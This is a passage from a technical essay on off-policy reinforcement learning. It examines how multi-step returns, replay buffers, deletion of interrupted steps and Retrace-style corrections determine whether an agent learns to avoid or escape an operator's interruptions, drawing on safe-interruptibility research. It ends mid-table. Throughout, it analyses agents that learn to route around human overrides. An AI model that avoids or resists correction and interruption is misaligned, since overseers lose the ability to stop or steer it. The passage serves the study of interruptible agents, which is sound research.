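Reweighting the whole return by the probabilities of the recorded actions removes the bias exactly, but *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) notes that the variance of such returns grows very quickly with $n$. It describes uncorrected returns as accepting a less accurate fixed point in exchange for lower variance. But the paper's own method, α-Retrace, appeared to match the speed of any uncorrected return with less bias. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) reports that, in tests on randomly generated decision processes, its own variant of Retrace was on the best frontier between bias and speed more often than $n$-step returns were.

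The bias matters less when the behaviour policy is closer to the greedy policy. The mountain car agent took a random action on only one step in ten, so most of the gaps in the bias formula were zero. Kozuno and colleagues prove that Peng's algorithm converges to the optimal policy if each update makes the new behaviour policy a mixture of the current greedy policy, with weight $\alpha \geq 1-\lambda$, and the previous behaviour policy. It converges because the behaviour policy that generates the data approaches the greedy target policy. They regard this mixture as a fair description of ordinary training, in which a buffer holds the agent's own recent behaviour.

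Operator interruptions break the condition. If the agent can escape only 40% of the interruptions in $s_2$, the executed policy there never converges to the greedy one. None of the benchmark experiments in which the bias looks harmless included overrides, so their results are weak evidence about an agent under frequent supervision.

Kozuno and colleagues ran a small test of what happens when the data stay far from the target policy. The agent descends a binary tree in which the leftmost leaf gives a reward of 1 and the rightmost gives 0.5, and a fixed behaviour policy goes right 70% of the time. As the tree got deeper, Peng's algorithm with $\lambda = 1$, which estimates the value of the behaviour policy itself, soon did worse than one-step learning. One-step learning and Retrace still found the better leaf at a depth of six. In the deepest trees, Peng's algorithm with $\lambda = 1$ did better.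 With ten moves, a run that always goes left occurs about six times in a million, so methods that rely on the greedy path learned nothing, while Peng's algorithm found the leaf worth 0.5.

Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in robot training with hindsight relabelling, which stores a failed attempt as if the robot's goal had been the place it reached. The recorded actions then come from a policy that was given a different goal. In simulated tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand, performance fell as they increased $n$. The estimated bias was usually larger for three steps than for two, and larger for the hand task, where the average penalty was higher. They reduced the problem in two ways, by averaging over windows of different lengths and by replacing the recorded steps with steps that a learned model of the environment predicted for the current policy.

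### Long returns without the bias

Two recent lines of work keep the long window and try to remove its bias in other ways. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) changes how the network learns from the target. Ordinary training penalises an estimate equally for being above or below the target. The paper's expectile loss, with a level $\tau$ of 0.8, gives four times as much weight to targets above the estimate as to targets below it, so unlucky or badly chosen follow-up actions pull the estimate down less.

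In the two-state world with $n=2$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the targets for taking $a$ in $s_1$ are 2 and 1.5, equally often, if the estimate for $s_1$ is correct, so their average is 1.75. With $\tau = 0.8$, the estimate that balances the weighted errors is 1.9, since $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2 \times 0.4$. The operator then lowers the estimate by 0.1 instead of 0.25, which corresponds to an interruption weight of 0.2 (own calculation). In a deterministic world, the bias disappears at $\tau = 1$ for actions that the data cover. However, the loss treats low returns the same way whatever their cause. With $\tau = 0.8$, it would value a lottery ticket that pays 1 half the time at 0.8, and it would give low returns caused by a slipping gripper as little weight as those caused by an operator. For random environments, Ghanem and Ghogho prove limits on the error in both directions, with noise terms that don't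 grow with the length of the window. They tested the method with a single $\tau$ on 27 manipulation and navigation tasks, where it was competitive overall with a recent method built for long horizons.

The other approach changes what the value estimate refers to. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) trains a critic on whole sequences of $h$ actions instead of single ones:

$$Q(s_t, a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}) \leftarrow r_t + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{t+h-1} + \gamma^h\, Q(s_{t+h}, \text{next sequence})$$

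Reward information still propagates back $h$ steps at a time, but each return is now paired with the actions that produced it. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the absence of bias. The critic conditions on the recorded actions, which are the ones that earned the rewards.

Learning values for whole action sequences handles interruptions the way one-step Q-learning does. With sequences of two actions, when the operator forces $b$, the agent updates the entry for "$a$, then $b$", which is worth 1.5. The entry for "$a$, then $a$" stays at 2, so the agent keeps going to $s_2$. This holds if the program logs the executed actions and the operator lets the agent complete the better sequence often enough to learn its value. The second condition becomes harder to meet as sequences get longer. With two actions to choose from, there are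 1,024 different sequences of ten. If a sequence visits a state five times and the operator intervenes on half the visits to that state, the agent completes only about 3% of such sequences without intervention.

Training a policy to propose good long sequences is also difficult, so *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) keeps the long sequences in the critic and has the policy choose only a shorter one. The methods in these papers are meant for learning from fixed datasets and then fine-tuning on new experience, and they address the mismatch between the dataset's policy and the agent's own. An agent trained this way would presumably drink the whisky, because among the sequences it could follow after the flask, the one that leads straight to the gold still has the highest value.

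## Replay buffers: learning from the agent's earlier behaviour

A multi-step target can include an override that happened a few steps after the action whose value the program is updating. The override may be very old, because most deep off-policy agents learn from a replay buffer, which contains the behaviour of many earlier versions of the agent, including anything an operator forced them to do. In one-step Q-learning with an exact table, old data affect how fast the estimates improve but not the values they converge to. If the agent uses a neural network instead, the mix of states in the buffer can change those values too, and overrides change that mix.

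### How old the data get

For one-step Q-learning, each item in the buffer is a single recorded step. Once the buffer is full, each new step overwrites the oldest one. At regular intervals, the program draws a small batch of items, often 32, and updates the network on them. The simplest method gives every item the same chance of being drawn, while prioritised replay favours items whose targets differ a lot from the network's current estimates.

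Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, define the capacity of a buffer as the number of steps it holds, and the replay ratio as the number of updates the program makes per new step. The age of a stored step, or its staleness, is the number of updates since the agent took it. Capacity and replay ratio determine the age of the oldest step:

$$\text{age of the oldest step} = \text{capacity} \times \text{replay ratio}$$

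The original DQN stores a million steps and makes one update for every four new steps, a replay ratio of 0.25, so the oldest data in its buffer are 250,000 updates old. With batches of 32, it samples each step about $32 \times 0.25 = 8$ times before overwriting it. Some papers call this second number the replay ratio, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

If the buffer is made ten times larger and the replay ratio stays the same, the oldest data become ten times older. To keep their age the same, the agent has to collect ten times as much new data per update. Fedus and colleagues treat age as a rough proxy for how off-policy the data are, since an older policy is more likely to differ from the current one. The proxy fails if, for example, the agent cycles through a few policies.

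### With exact tables, old data change only the speed

Suppose the buffer contains a step in which the robot took $a$ in $s_2$, received 1 and moved to $s_1$. As with fresh data, it doesn't matter who chose $a$, or which version of the agent was running at the time. The program computes the step's target only when it draws the step, using the highest entry for $s_1$ in the current table. An old step therefore gives the same target, on average, as a new one.

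The contents of the buffer determine how often the program updates each table entry. Suppose the entry for $a$ in $s_2$ is wrong and each update removes 10% of the error. If 20 draws from $s_2$ all contain $a$, 12% of the error remains. If the operator forced $b$ on 60% of the visits, only about 8 of the draws contain $a$, and 43% remains (own calculation). Both tables converge to the same values if the program keeps drawing both actions. The buffer also has to be large enough to represent chance events. If it rains on half of the robot's trips but the buffer holds only three dry ones, a table trained on them settles at the values of a world without rain.

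This result depends on what the program stores. If it logs the intended action, each step reflects how often the operator was intervening at the time, and the table averages over all the intervention rates in the buffer. SARSA also averages over past behaviour if the program stores the next action with each step. Expected SARSA recomputes its average each time it draws a step, so it applies the current policy to old steps.

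Multi-step returns also preserve old overrides. Suppose the robot in the two-state world learns from 2-step returns and a buffer of a million steps. The operator, who has never intervened before, starts to force $b$ on half of the visits to $s_2$. After 300,000 steps, about 30% of the stored visits come from the new period, so 15% of the stored visits contain an override. At this rate, the robot stops using the route consistently. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, it would reach this point after 30,000 steps (own calculation). A large buffer therefore delays the robot's response to a change in supervision and keeps old overrides in its targets for a while after the operator stops.

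### With shared estimates, the mix changes the answer

Because a neural network's estimates share parameters, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The simplest case is two states that the network can't tell apart, such as two warehouse aisles that look the same to the robot's camera. Suppose the first aisle is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. The network has to give both the same estimate $v$, and training minimises the average squared error over the buffer. If 80% of the stored steps come from the first aisle, this error is

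$$0.8\,(1-v)^2 + 0.2\,(0-v)^2$$

which is smallest at $v = 0.8$. Now the operator starts to intervene at the junction before the aisles, and sends the robot into the second one on 37.5% of its trips. The share of the second aisle rises to $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and the estimate falls to 0.5 (own calculation).

One-step Q-learning does not prevent this, even when the log records the executed actions. The operator never touches the robot inside the aisles, and every target there is correct. But the estimate is still 0.5, so if the robot can earn 0.6 elsewhere, it now avoids both aisles, including the one worth 1. A change in the robot's own behaviour can have the same effect. If the robot began to choose its aisle at random, the mix would also be 50/50 and the estimate 0.5, even though Q-learning's target does not account for exploration.

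*Commit to the Bit* (2026) gives an example in which Q-learning fails outright, even without an operator. The agent is in a corridor and should always go right, for a total reward of 0, because leaving on the left ends the run with a reward of −1. If the agent can't distinguish some of the states along the corridor, it has to use one estimate for states with completely different values.

Networks rarely merge states this completely. If the inputs differ, a large enough network with enough data and training can fit both states, and the mix no longer matters much. It still matters for states that the buffer seldom contains, because the network has to extrapolate to them from other states.

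Bootstrapping can make the problem much worse. Suppose a single parameter $u$ determines the estimates for two consecutive states, which are $u$ for the first and $2u$ for the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of $u$ is 0. The first state's target is $\gamma \times 2u$. The second state ends the run, so its target is 0. If a share $p$ of the sampled steps comes from the first state, the average update to $u$ is proportional to

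$$p\,(2\gamma u - u) + (1-p)\times 2\,(0 - 2u) = \big[\,p\,(2\gamma+3) - 4\,\big]\,u$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bracket is negative and $u$ shrinks to 0 as long as $p$ is below $5/6$, as it is for an agent that learns from its own complete runs ($p = 0.5$). If the first state appears more than five times as often as the second, $p$ exceeds $5/6$, the bracket is positive, and $u$ grows without limit, even though the agent has never received a reward (own calculation).

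Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, derive a general condition of this kind for neural networks. They show that part of the condition holds automatically when the data come from the target policy. When the data come from a different policy, the difference between the two policies can make the unstable term arbitrarily large. The network's nonlinearity can also cause instability, even with on-policy data.

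### Capacity and age in Atari games

Fedus and colleagues measured the effects of capacity and age separately. They trained a simplified version of Rainbow on 14 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. They varied the buffer's capacity from 100,000 to 10 million steps and the age of its oldest step from 25,000 to 25 million updates. The table gives the median percentage change in score relative to Rainbow's standard setting of a million steps and 250,000 updates.

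| Age of the oldest step (updates) | Capacity 100,000 | Capacity 1 million | Capacity 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9 | −77.4 | −54.6 |
| 2.5 million | −78.1 | −56.8 | +28.7 |
| 250,000 | −70.0 | 0 | +18.3 |
| 25,000 | −31.9 | +16.9 | not run |

Larger buffers generally did better at a given data age, and fresher data generally did better at a given capacity. The main exception is at the largest capacity, where the result fell from +28.7 to +18.3 with fresher data. Fedus and colleagues trace this fall to *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games with very rare rewards, where agents that learned only from the newest policies didn't seem to find the reward.

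The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data's composition. Every agent made the same number of updates, so an agent with a larger buffer and the same maximum age had to play more. At an age of 250,000 updates, the agent with 10 million steps of capacity played ten times as much as standard Rainbow. Some of its advantage probably comes from having seen more of each game.

The original DQN didn't benefit from a larger buffer. With ten times the capacity, its median score changed by +0.1% at a fixed replay ratio and by −0.4% at a fixed age, compared with +28.7% and +18.3% for Rainbow. To find the reason, Fedus and colleagues added each of Rainbow's four extra components to DQN separately and repeated the test on 20 games. The larger buffer changed DQN's score by +24.8% with 3-step returns, and by between −3.0% and +1.5% with any of the other components. They also removed each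 component from Rainbow. Without multi-step returns, Rainbow's score fell by 2.3% when the buffer grew, but it still rose by at least 17% when any other component was removed.

This is surprising, because the bias of uncorrected returns should grow as the data get older. Fedus and colleagues therefore tested an extreme case, in which agents learned only from a fixed dataset of 200 million frames that another DQN agent had produced. Multi-step returns still improved the scores, and $n = 3$ did well.

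Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for why a larger buffer helps when an agent learns from multi-step returns. The first is that these returns give the bootstrapped estimate less weight, which might stabilise learning from old data. However, one-step learning with an equally small weight gained nothing from a larger buffer. The second is that multi-step returns are noisier, and a larger buffer moderates the noise by holding more varied data. Removing a source of randomness from the games reduced the gains from a larger buffer but didn't eliminate them, so noise explains only part of the effect.

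Designers have a good reason to combine large buffers with multi-step returns, but the combination is unfavourable for an agent under supervision because multi-step returns carry the operator's old overrides into the targets. The games have no operator, so the experiments show only that the bias from the agent's own past behaviour is tolerable.

### How much a policy changes in one update

The age of a step doesn't show how much the policy has changed since. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the change directly by comparing the greedy action in states from the buffer before and after a single update. In a DQN-type agent playing 15 Atari games, one update on 32 steps changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. In a variant of R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, it changed in about 6%. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners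 how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

If the greedy action changes in 10% of states per update, it changes about a million times in an average state over the 10 million updates of a full DQN run. It changes about 25,000 times during the 250,000 updates that a step can stay in the buffer (own calculation). Even data a few updates old are therefore strictly off-policy. But many of the changes seem to make no difference to the score. In *Pong*, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving.

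Keeping the data distribution fixed didn't stop the churn, and neither did replacing the bootstrapped targets with complete recorded returns. Switching to a linear approximation greatly reduced it. Schaul and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can affect every state. The mix of states matters in the two-aisle example for the same reason, since an update for one state also affects others.

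Churn also acts as exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that agents often learned well with the exploration rate set to zero after the start of training, but that performance often collapsed when they also removed most of the churn from the behaviour by choosing actions with an older copy of the network. An agent's stated exploration rate can therefore understate how much it explores. An Expected SARSA target that averages over the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule accounts for $\varepsilon$ but not for churn, whereas SARSA's recorded next actions reflect both.

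Churn also makes Orseau and Armstrong's theorem harder to apply. Their proof assumes that the intended policy becomes greedy with respect to a table that converges. A network whose preferred action still changes in 5% of states per update hasn't converged in this sense, even if its score can't go any higher.

Old data causes a further problem for agents with a memory. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from each step to the next as a summary of what has happened so far. To learn from a step in the middle of a run, the program needs the summary at that point. It can store the summary with the step, but an earlier version of the network produced it, and the same numbers may mean something different in the current version. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues call this problem recurrent state staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Stale summaries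 can distort an estimate even if the old policy chose the same actions as the current one, so correcting for the actions doesn't remove the problem. One remedy is to run the current network over some of the preceding steps to rebuild the summary, then train only on the steps that follow. Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games.

### Learning from another agent's data

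Whose experience an agent learns from can affect how well it learns, not only how fast. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this with pairs of agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same architecture but different initial parameters, and it learned from the same batches in the same order without choosing any actions during training. It generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average across 57 Atari games.

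To give the passive agent the most favourable data they could, Ostrovski and colleagues then trained an agent normally, froze its policy and continued to train a copy on data from the frozen policy. The copy started with a nearly optimal policy, the same one that generated the data, but its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. When they froze the buffer instead of the policy, performance collapsed more slowly.

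The copy also collapsed when it learned with SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, from data that its own initial policy had produced. The SARSA estimates were accurate for the actions in the data but wrong for actions that the policy rarely took, and the agent picked some of those because the network overestimated them. Training on complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping, gave a similar result. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the collapse happens because the network extrapolates wrongly to actions that the data don't cover well, and that bootstrapping only amplifies the problem.

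The remedies they tried support this explanation. More exploration by the active agent helped the passive one by adding more of the rare actions to the data. Making the game more random didn't help, and extra updates on the same data made the results worse. The passive agent did as well as the active one when it trained only the last layer of the network and shared the rest with the active agent. The gap also shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own experience, and it disappeared at 50%.

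An agent that an operator often overrides is partly a passive learner. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, $\theta$ rises towards 1, so the agent's own choices make up a shrinking share of the data from the states where it can be interrupted. With the schedule described earlier, the share is 1% after 10,000 visits to such a state. Ostrovski and colleagues tested shares of whole training batches, and their data came from a similar agent with the same goal, so a designer couldn't rely on their 10% to 20% as a threshold. But their result shows why occasional appearances of an action may not be enough for a network, although the theorem for tables requires only that each action appear infinitely often, however small its share.

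### Deep Q-learning without a buffer

Gallici and colleagues removed the buffer. Their algorithm, PQN (parallelised Q-network), runs many copies of the environment at once and updates the network on the steps as they arrive. It also drops the target network and relies on LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network, for stability. Gallici and colleagues prove that LayerNorm, together with a penalty on large parameters, makes this kind of learning converge even with off-policy data. They report that PQN is competitive with Rainbow on Atari games and up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN.

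PQN is still off-policy by the textbook definition, because its target uses the value of the best action while the agent explores. But its data come from the current policy, or very nearly. An operator's override therefore affects the mix of states in the training data immediately, and the effect ends soon after the operator stops. A large buffer would spread the same change over a million steps.

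The estimates still depend on the mix despite the convergence proof. Gallici and colleagues note that an algorithm can converge to incorrect estimates. In the two-aisle example, LayerNorm would keep the estimate stable, but its value would still be 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how often the operator intervened.

PQN also replaces one-step targets with $\lambda$-returns, according to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds a new image-processing network on top of PQN. The paper's description of PQN doesn't mention cutting the return at non-greedy actions. If PQN doesn't cut it there, its targets are those of Peng's Q($\lambda$), with an interruption weight of $w = \lambda\theta$. Dropping the buffer would then remove the oldest overrides but leave the recent ones in the target.

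### Deleting interrupted steps

A program that knows when the operator intervened could leave those steps out of the buffer. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two actions. One is worth $\gamma/2$, and the other is worth $\gamma/3$ and leads to a fork with a good branch and a poor one. An operator interrupts every run that reaches the poor branch, and the program deletes the whole run. The remaining runs all take the good branch, so the fork appears to be worth $2/3$ instead of $1/3$, and the action that leads there appears to be worth $2\gamma/3$. The agent therefore comes to prefer that action and gets interrupted more often, whereas SARSA would learn to avoid the operator in such a world.

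*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that a different kind of deletion is safe. Its definition of safe interruptibility requires that each agent keeps exploring and that interruptions don't change the distribution of an update, given the current estimates, state and action. A single Q-learning agent meets this definition without deleting anything, and so do several Q-learning agents if each one observes all the others' actions.

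Agents that see only their own actions don't meet it. In the paper's counterexample, two Q-learning agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. An operator sometimes forces the first agent to choose 0 and, with probability $\theta$, forces the second to choose 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and explores at rate $\varepsilon$. When the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward with probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% at $\theta = 0.9$. The first agent can't see that the operator forced its partner's choice, so it learns a lower value for 0.

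The paper's solution is to signal all agents whenever any of them is interrupted, and to delete those steps. Learning then proceeds as if there were no interruptions. The proof requires that, given the state and the actions, the reward and the next state don't depend on whether an interruption took place. Deletion in the fork example breaks this condition, because the program removes a step depending on where it led. If a program deletes every step that leads to a certain state, that state appears unreachable.

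The condition also applies to multi-step returns. Suppose the robot takes a step towards the fork, and the operator interrupts it on the poor branch. If the program discards every return that contains an override, only returns from the good branch are left, and the program again overestimates the fork's value. If the program instead ends the return at the interrupted state and bootstraps there, the poor branch stays in the average. Bootstrapping there requires a sound value estimate for the poor branch, so the agent must sometimes act on that branch without interruption.

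With a neural network, even the safe kind of deletion may leave the mix of states distorted. In the two-aisle example, the operator intervenes only at the junction. Deleting the interrupted steps removes the forced turns but keeps the steps that follow in the second aisle, so the mix stays at 50/50 and the estimate at 0.5. Deleting the whole trip whenever the operator forces a turn restores the mix to 80/20 and the estimate to 0.8. This works because the operator's decision doesn't depend on how the trip turns out, as it does in the fork example, where deleting whole trips fails.

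Deleting interrupted steps can even make learning unstable. In the example with the estimates $u$ and $2u$, an agent that learns from complete runs sees both states equally often. If the operator takes over on more than 80% of visits to the second state and the program deletes those steps, the first state appears more than five times as often as the second in the remaining data, and the estimates diverge (own calculation). Keeping the interrupted steps would prevent this.

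*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* leaves neural networks to future work. It warns that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggests sampling steps more often if the last interruption was long ago. This would help in the two-aisle example, where the steps after a forced turn distort the mix of training data. But states close to a frequent interruption would then be rare in training, so the network would have to extrapolate to them. Another option is to keep every step and reweight it. *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* reweights whole episodes, using the ratio of the target policy's action probabilities to the behaviour policy's.

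### Tests with interrupted agents

Leike and colleagues' off-switch experiment tested Rainbow, a deep agent with a replay buffer. Rainbow ignored the interruptions once the program logged the executed action. But the experiment used a small gridworld with a single interruption tile, and it doesn't show how the buffer contributed to the result or whether frequent overrides in one part of a larger environment would distort the estimates elsewhere.

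In an online notebook, Möhn tested simpler agents that balanced a pole on a moving cart, using linear estimates instead of a neural network. The program ended the run whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. Each algorithm trained from scratch at least 156 times, for 200 runs each time. With these interruptions, the cart's average position was further left, at −0.116 instead of −0.056 under SARSA($\lambda$) and −0.160 instead of −0.074 under Q-learning. The comparison excludes everything after the cart crossed the one-unit line.

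Q-learning therefore seemed to respond to the interruptions at least as much as SARSA, contrary to what the theorems might suggest. However, the interruptions ended the run instead of forcing an action, and if the program recorded them as true endings, Q-learning would be expected to avoid them. The results also took a long time to stabilise, and Möhn didn't rule out programming errors and ended with a list of questions instead of a conclusion.

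A more informative experiment would keep the update rule and the log fixed, have an operator override a deep agent in one region of a larger environment, and measure how the agent's estimates change in regions where the operator never intervenes. Tabular one-step Q-learning would converge to the same estimates in those regions at any intervention rate. Any lasting difference in the deep agent would come from the mix of data and the shared parameters. Repeating the experiment with several buffer sizes would show how long the effect lasts after the operator stops.

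## Importance-sampling corrections: Retrace, V-trace and tree backup

Off-policy corrections are meant to remove the effects of old behaviour, including an operator's overrides, from multi-step targets. They compare how likely the target policy is to take each recorded action with how likely the behaviour policy was, and adjust how much the later steps count. Whether this stops an agent from learning about its operator depends on where the comparison enters the update and which probabilities the program logged.

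### The importance ratio and its variance

The importance ratio of a recorded action is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $\mu$ the behaviour policy. Take the same case as for Expected SARSA, with $\theta = 0.5$ in $s_2$, where the intended policy gives $a$ and $b$ probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the executed policy 0.45 and 0.55. If the intended policy is the target, the ratio is $0.9/0.45 = 2$ for $a$ and $0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$ for $b$. The robot earns 0.45 per visit on average in the data. With each reward multiplied by its ratio, the average becomes $0.45 \times 2 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.18 \times 0 = 0.9$, which is what the intended policy would earn. (These are own calculations, as are all later figures for this world.)

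To correct a longer return, the program multiplies the ratios of all the recorded actions after the first. This keeps the average correct, but the variation compounds. Over ten visits to $s_2$, the product has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 20. More than a third of the total weight comes from runs in which the robot takes $a$ on all ten visits. Such a run occurs about once in 2,900 and has a weight of 1,024. The estimate is usually too low before such a run occurs and far too high just afterwards.

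Frequent interruptions make this worse, because the ratio for $a$ is $1/(1-\theta)$. This ratio grows without limit as $\theta$ rises towards 1, which Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires. Under the schedule described earlier, it reaches 100 after 10,000 visits. In the two-state world, if the agent always takes $a$ in $s_1$, the variance of the fully reweighted return becomes infinite once $\theta$ passes about 0.94.

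Even a single importance-sampling ratio can hurt performance. When Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton corrected one-step SARSA on the mountain car task, they multiplied the whole value of the next action by the ratio, and performance fell sharply. The target and behaviour policies both explored 10% of the time, so the ratio differed from 1 only when the greedy action had changed since the agent stored the step. With three actions, an exploratory action has a probability of 0.033 and the greedy one 0.933. If the stored next action was exploratory and has since become greedy, its ratio is 28. If its value is −100, the target becomes $-1 + 28 \times (-100) = -2{,}801$ instead of −101 (own calculation). If the stored action was greedy and no longer is, the target is about −4.6. Schaul and colleagues showed that greedy actions change often in deep agents, so neither case is rare.

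### Weighting errors instead of returns

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, write several corrections in one common form that avoids multiplying whole values:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,(c_{t+1}\cdots c_{t+k})\,\delta_{t+k}$$

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\sum_x \pi(x\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},x) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

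The term $\delta_t$ is the Expected SARSA error at step $t$. The trace coefficients $c$ determine how much of a later error reaches an earlier entry. If they are all 0, the update uses only the first error and is ordinary Expected SARSA.

If the table holds the correct values of the target policy, $\delta$ averages zero for every recorded action, whichever policy chose it, because $Q(s,a)$ already equals the average result of taking that action. The target policy's values are therefore a fixed point of the common form whatever the coefficients are, and the coefficients determine whether learning reaches them and how fast. For example, suppose the target policy is greedy and $b$ is forced in $s_2$. The reward is 0, the next state is worth 2, and the entry for $b$ is 1, so $\delta = 0 + 0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$. An uncorrected return compares the same outcome with the value of $a$, which is 2,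 and passes a loss of 1 back to $s_1$.

Munos and colleagues prove that it does if every coefficient satisfies

$$0 \le c \le \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

Under this condition, an average update reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, for any pair of policies. This holds because the error after an update is a weighted sum of the old errors. The old error for action $x$ in a later state $s$ has a weight proportional to $\pi(x\mid s) - \mu(x\mid s)\,c(x,s)$. The condition makes all these weights non-negative, and they add up to at most $\gamma$. If some were negative, errors with opposite signs could reinforce each other and break the bound.

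### Four choices of coefficient

The table gives the coefficients in $s_2$ with $\lambda = 1$. The last two columns show the quantity that must be non-negative for the proof to hold.

| Method | Coefficient $c$ | After $a$ | After $b$ | $\pi - \mu c$ for $a$ | $\pi - \mu c$ for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | $\pi/\mu$ | 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-policy Q($\lambda$) | $\lambda$ | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
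| Tree backup | $\lambda\pi$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.045 |
| Retrace | $\lambda\min(1,\pi/\mu)$ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0 |

On average, one importance-sampling update removes the whole error, but its products of ratios have the variance described above. Munos and colleagues show that if the coefficients are independent, the variance of the summed products can be finite only when each coefficient's variance is below $1/\gamma^2$.

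Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections*, omit the ratios and use only the value estimates to correct for the difference between the policies. The more the policies differ, the smaller $\lambda$ must be to guarantee convergence. Munos and colleagues give the bound as $\lambda < (1-\gamma)/(\gamma\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. In $s_2$ this difference is $0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the bound is 1.11, so any $\lambda$ is allowed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 0.011, which leaves almost nothing of the multi-step return. For learning the optimal policy, the bound is $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, or about 0.005 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

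Tree backup multiplies by the target policy's probability of the recorded action. Probabilities never exceed 1, so $\pi \le \pi/\mu$ and the condition always holds. But tree backup shortens returns even when there is nothing to correct. If the target and behaviour policies both choose evenly between two actions, each step halves the weight of everything after it, leaving about 0.1% after ten steps.

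Retrace caps the ratio at 1. When the policies match, the coefficient is $\lambda$ and the full return is kept. When they differ, Retrace reduces the coefficient only as much as the condition requires. In the two-state world, with $a$ always taken in $s_1$, one average update leaves at most 50% of the largest error with Expected SARSA, 31% with tree backup and 26% with Retrace.

Once Retrace has reduced the product, later actions with ratios above 1 cannot raise it, so it stays at 0.18 or lower after a forced $b$ in $s_2$. Munos and colleagues suggest a variant in which a later ratio may exceed 1 as long as the running product does not. If the robot takes $a$ on its next visit to $s_2$, the product recovers to 0.36. Their convergence proof for this variant covers only a fixed target policy.

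### Learning the optimal policy

The results so far assume a fixed target policy. Munos and colleagues also show that Retrace finds the optimal values if the target policy becomes greedy over time, even if the behaviour policy does not. *The Reactor* (2017), an actor-critic agent that uses Retrace, relies on the same guarantee. This guarantee matters for an agent under supervision because the policy executed in $s_2$ may never become greedy.

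However, the proof for learning from sampled runs assumes that two transition rules, one for the target policy and one for the part of it that the behaviour policy shares, give the same result in either order as learning proceeds. This holds, for example, when the behaviour policy picks the greedy action with the same probability in every state. An operator who intervenes in $s_2$ but never in $s_1$ breaks this condition. With $\theta = 0.5$ and little exploration, the greedy action has a probability of about 0.5 in $s_2$ and 1 in $s_1$. The result for average updates still holds for any behaviour policy, and Munos and colleagues list removing the extra assumption as an open question. The limitation probably comes from the proof technique, but the theorem as stated does not cover an agent that people interrupt in only some states.

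If the target policy is greedy from the start, the ratio of every non-greedy action is 0, so Retrace and tree backup both cut the return at the first non-greedy action and reduce to Watkins's Q($\lambda$). Daley therefore argues that ratios offer no middle ground in Q-learning, which motivates Gated Q($\lambda$), a method that attenuates returns without ratios. The argument doesn't apply to agents whose target policy keeps some exploration. Munos and colleagues used the current exploration policy as the target in their experiments, and they point out that a less greedy target may speed up learning because it cuts fewer returns.

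Daley also describes the version with $c=\lambda$ and a greedy target, called "naive Q($\lambda$)", as severely biased. The fixed-point argument above suggests instead that its individual updates are inaccurate while the estimates are still wrong, but that its fixed point is correct, though it isn't guaranteed to reach it.

### Results on Atari games

Munos and colleagues tested the coefficients on 60 Atari games, averaging four runs per setting. Their agent was modelled on DQN and replayed 16-step sequences. With $\lambda = 1$, Retrace had the highest final score in 30 games, tree backup in about half as many, and one-step Q-learning in 12. Off-policy Q($\lambda$) failed almost completely, scoring 1.21 in *Breakout* against 298.75 for Retrace, and −20.99 in *Pong* against 20.20.

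The results for other values of $\lambda$ show how this failure sets in. For each value, the paper rescales the scores in every game so that the worst of the four algorithms gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages over the games.

| $\lambda$ | Tree backup | Retrace | Off-policy Q($\lambda$) |
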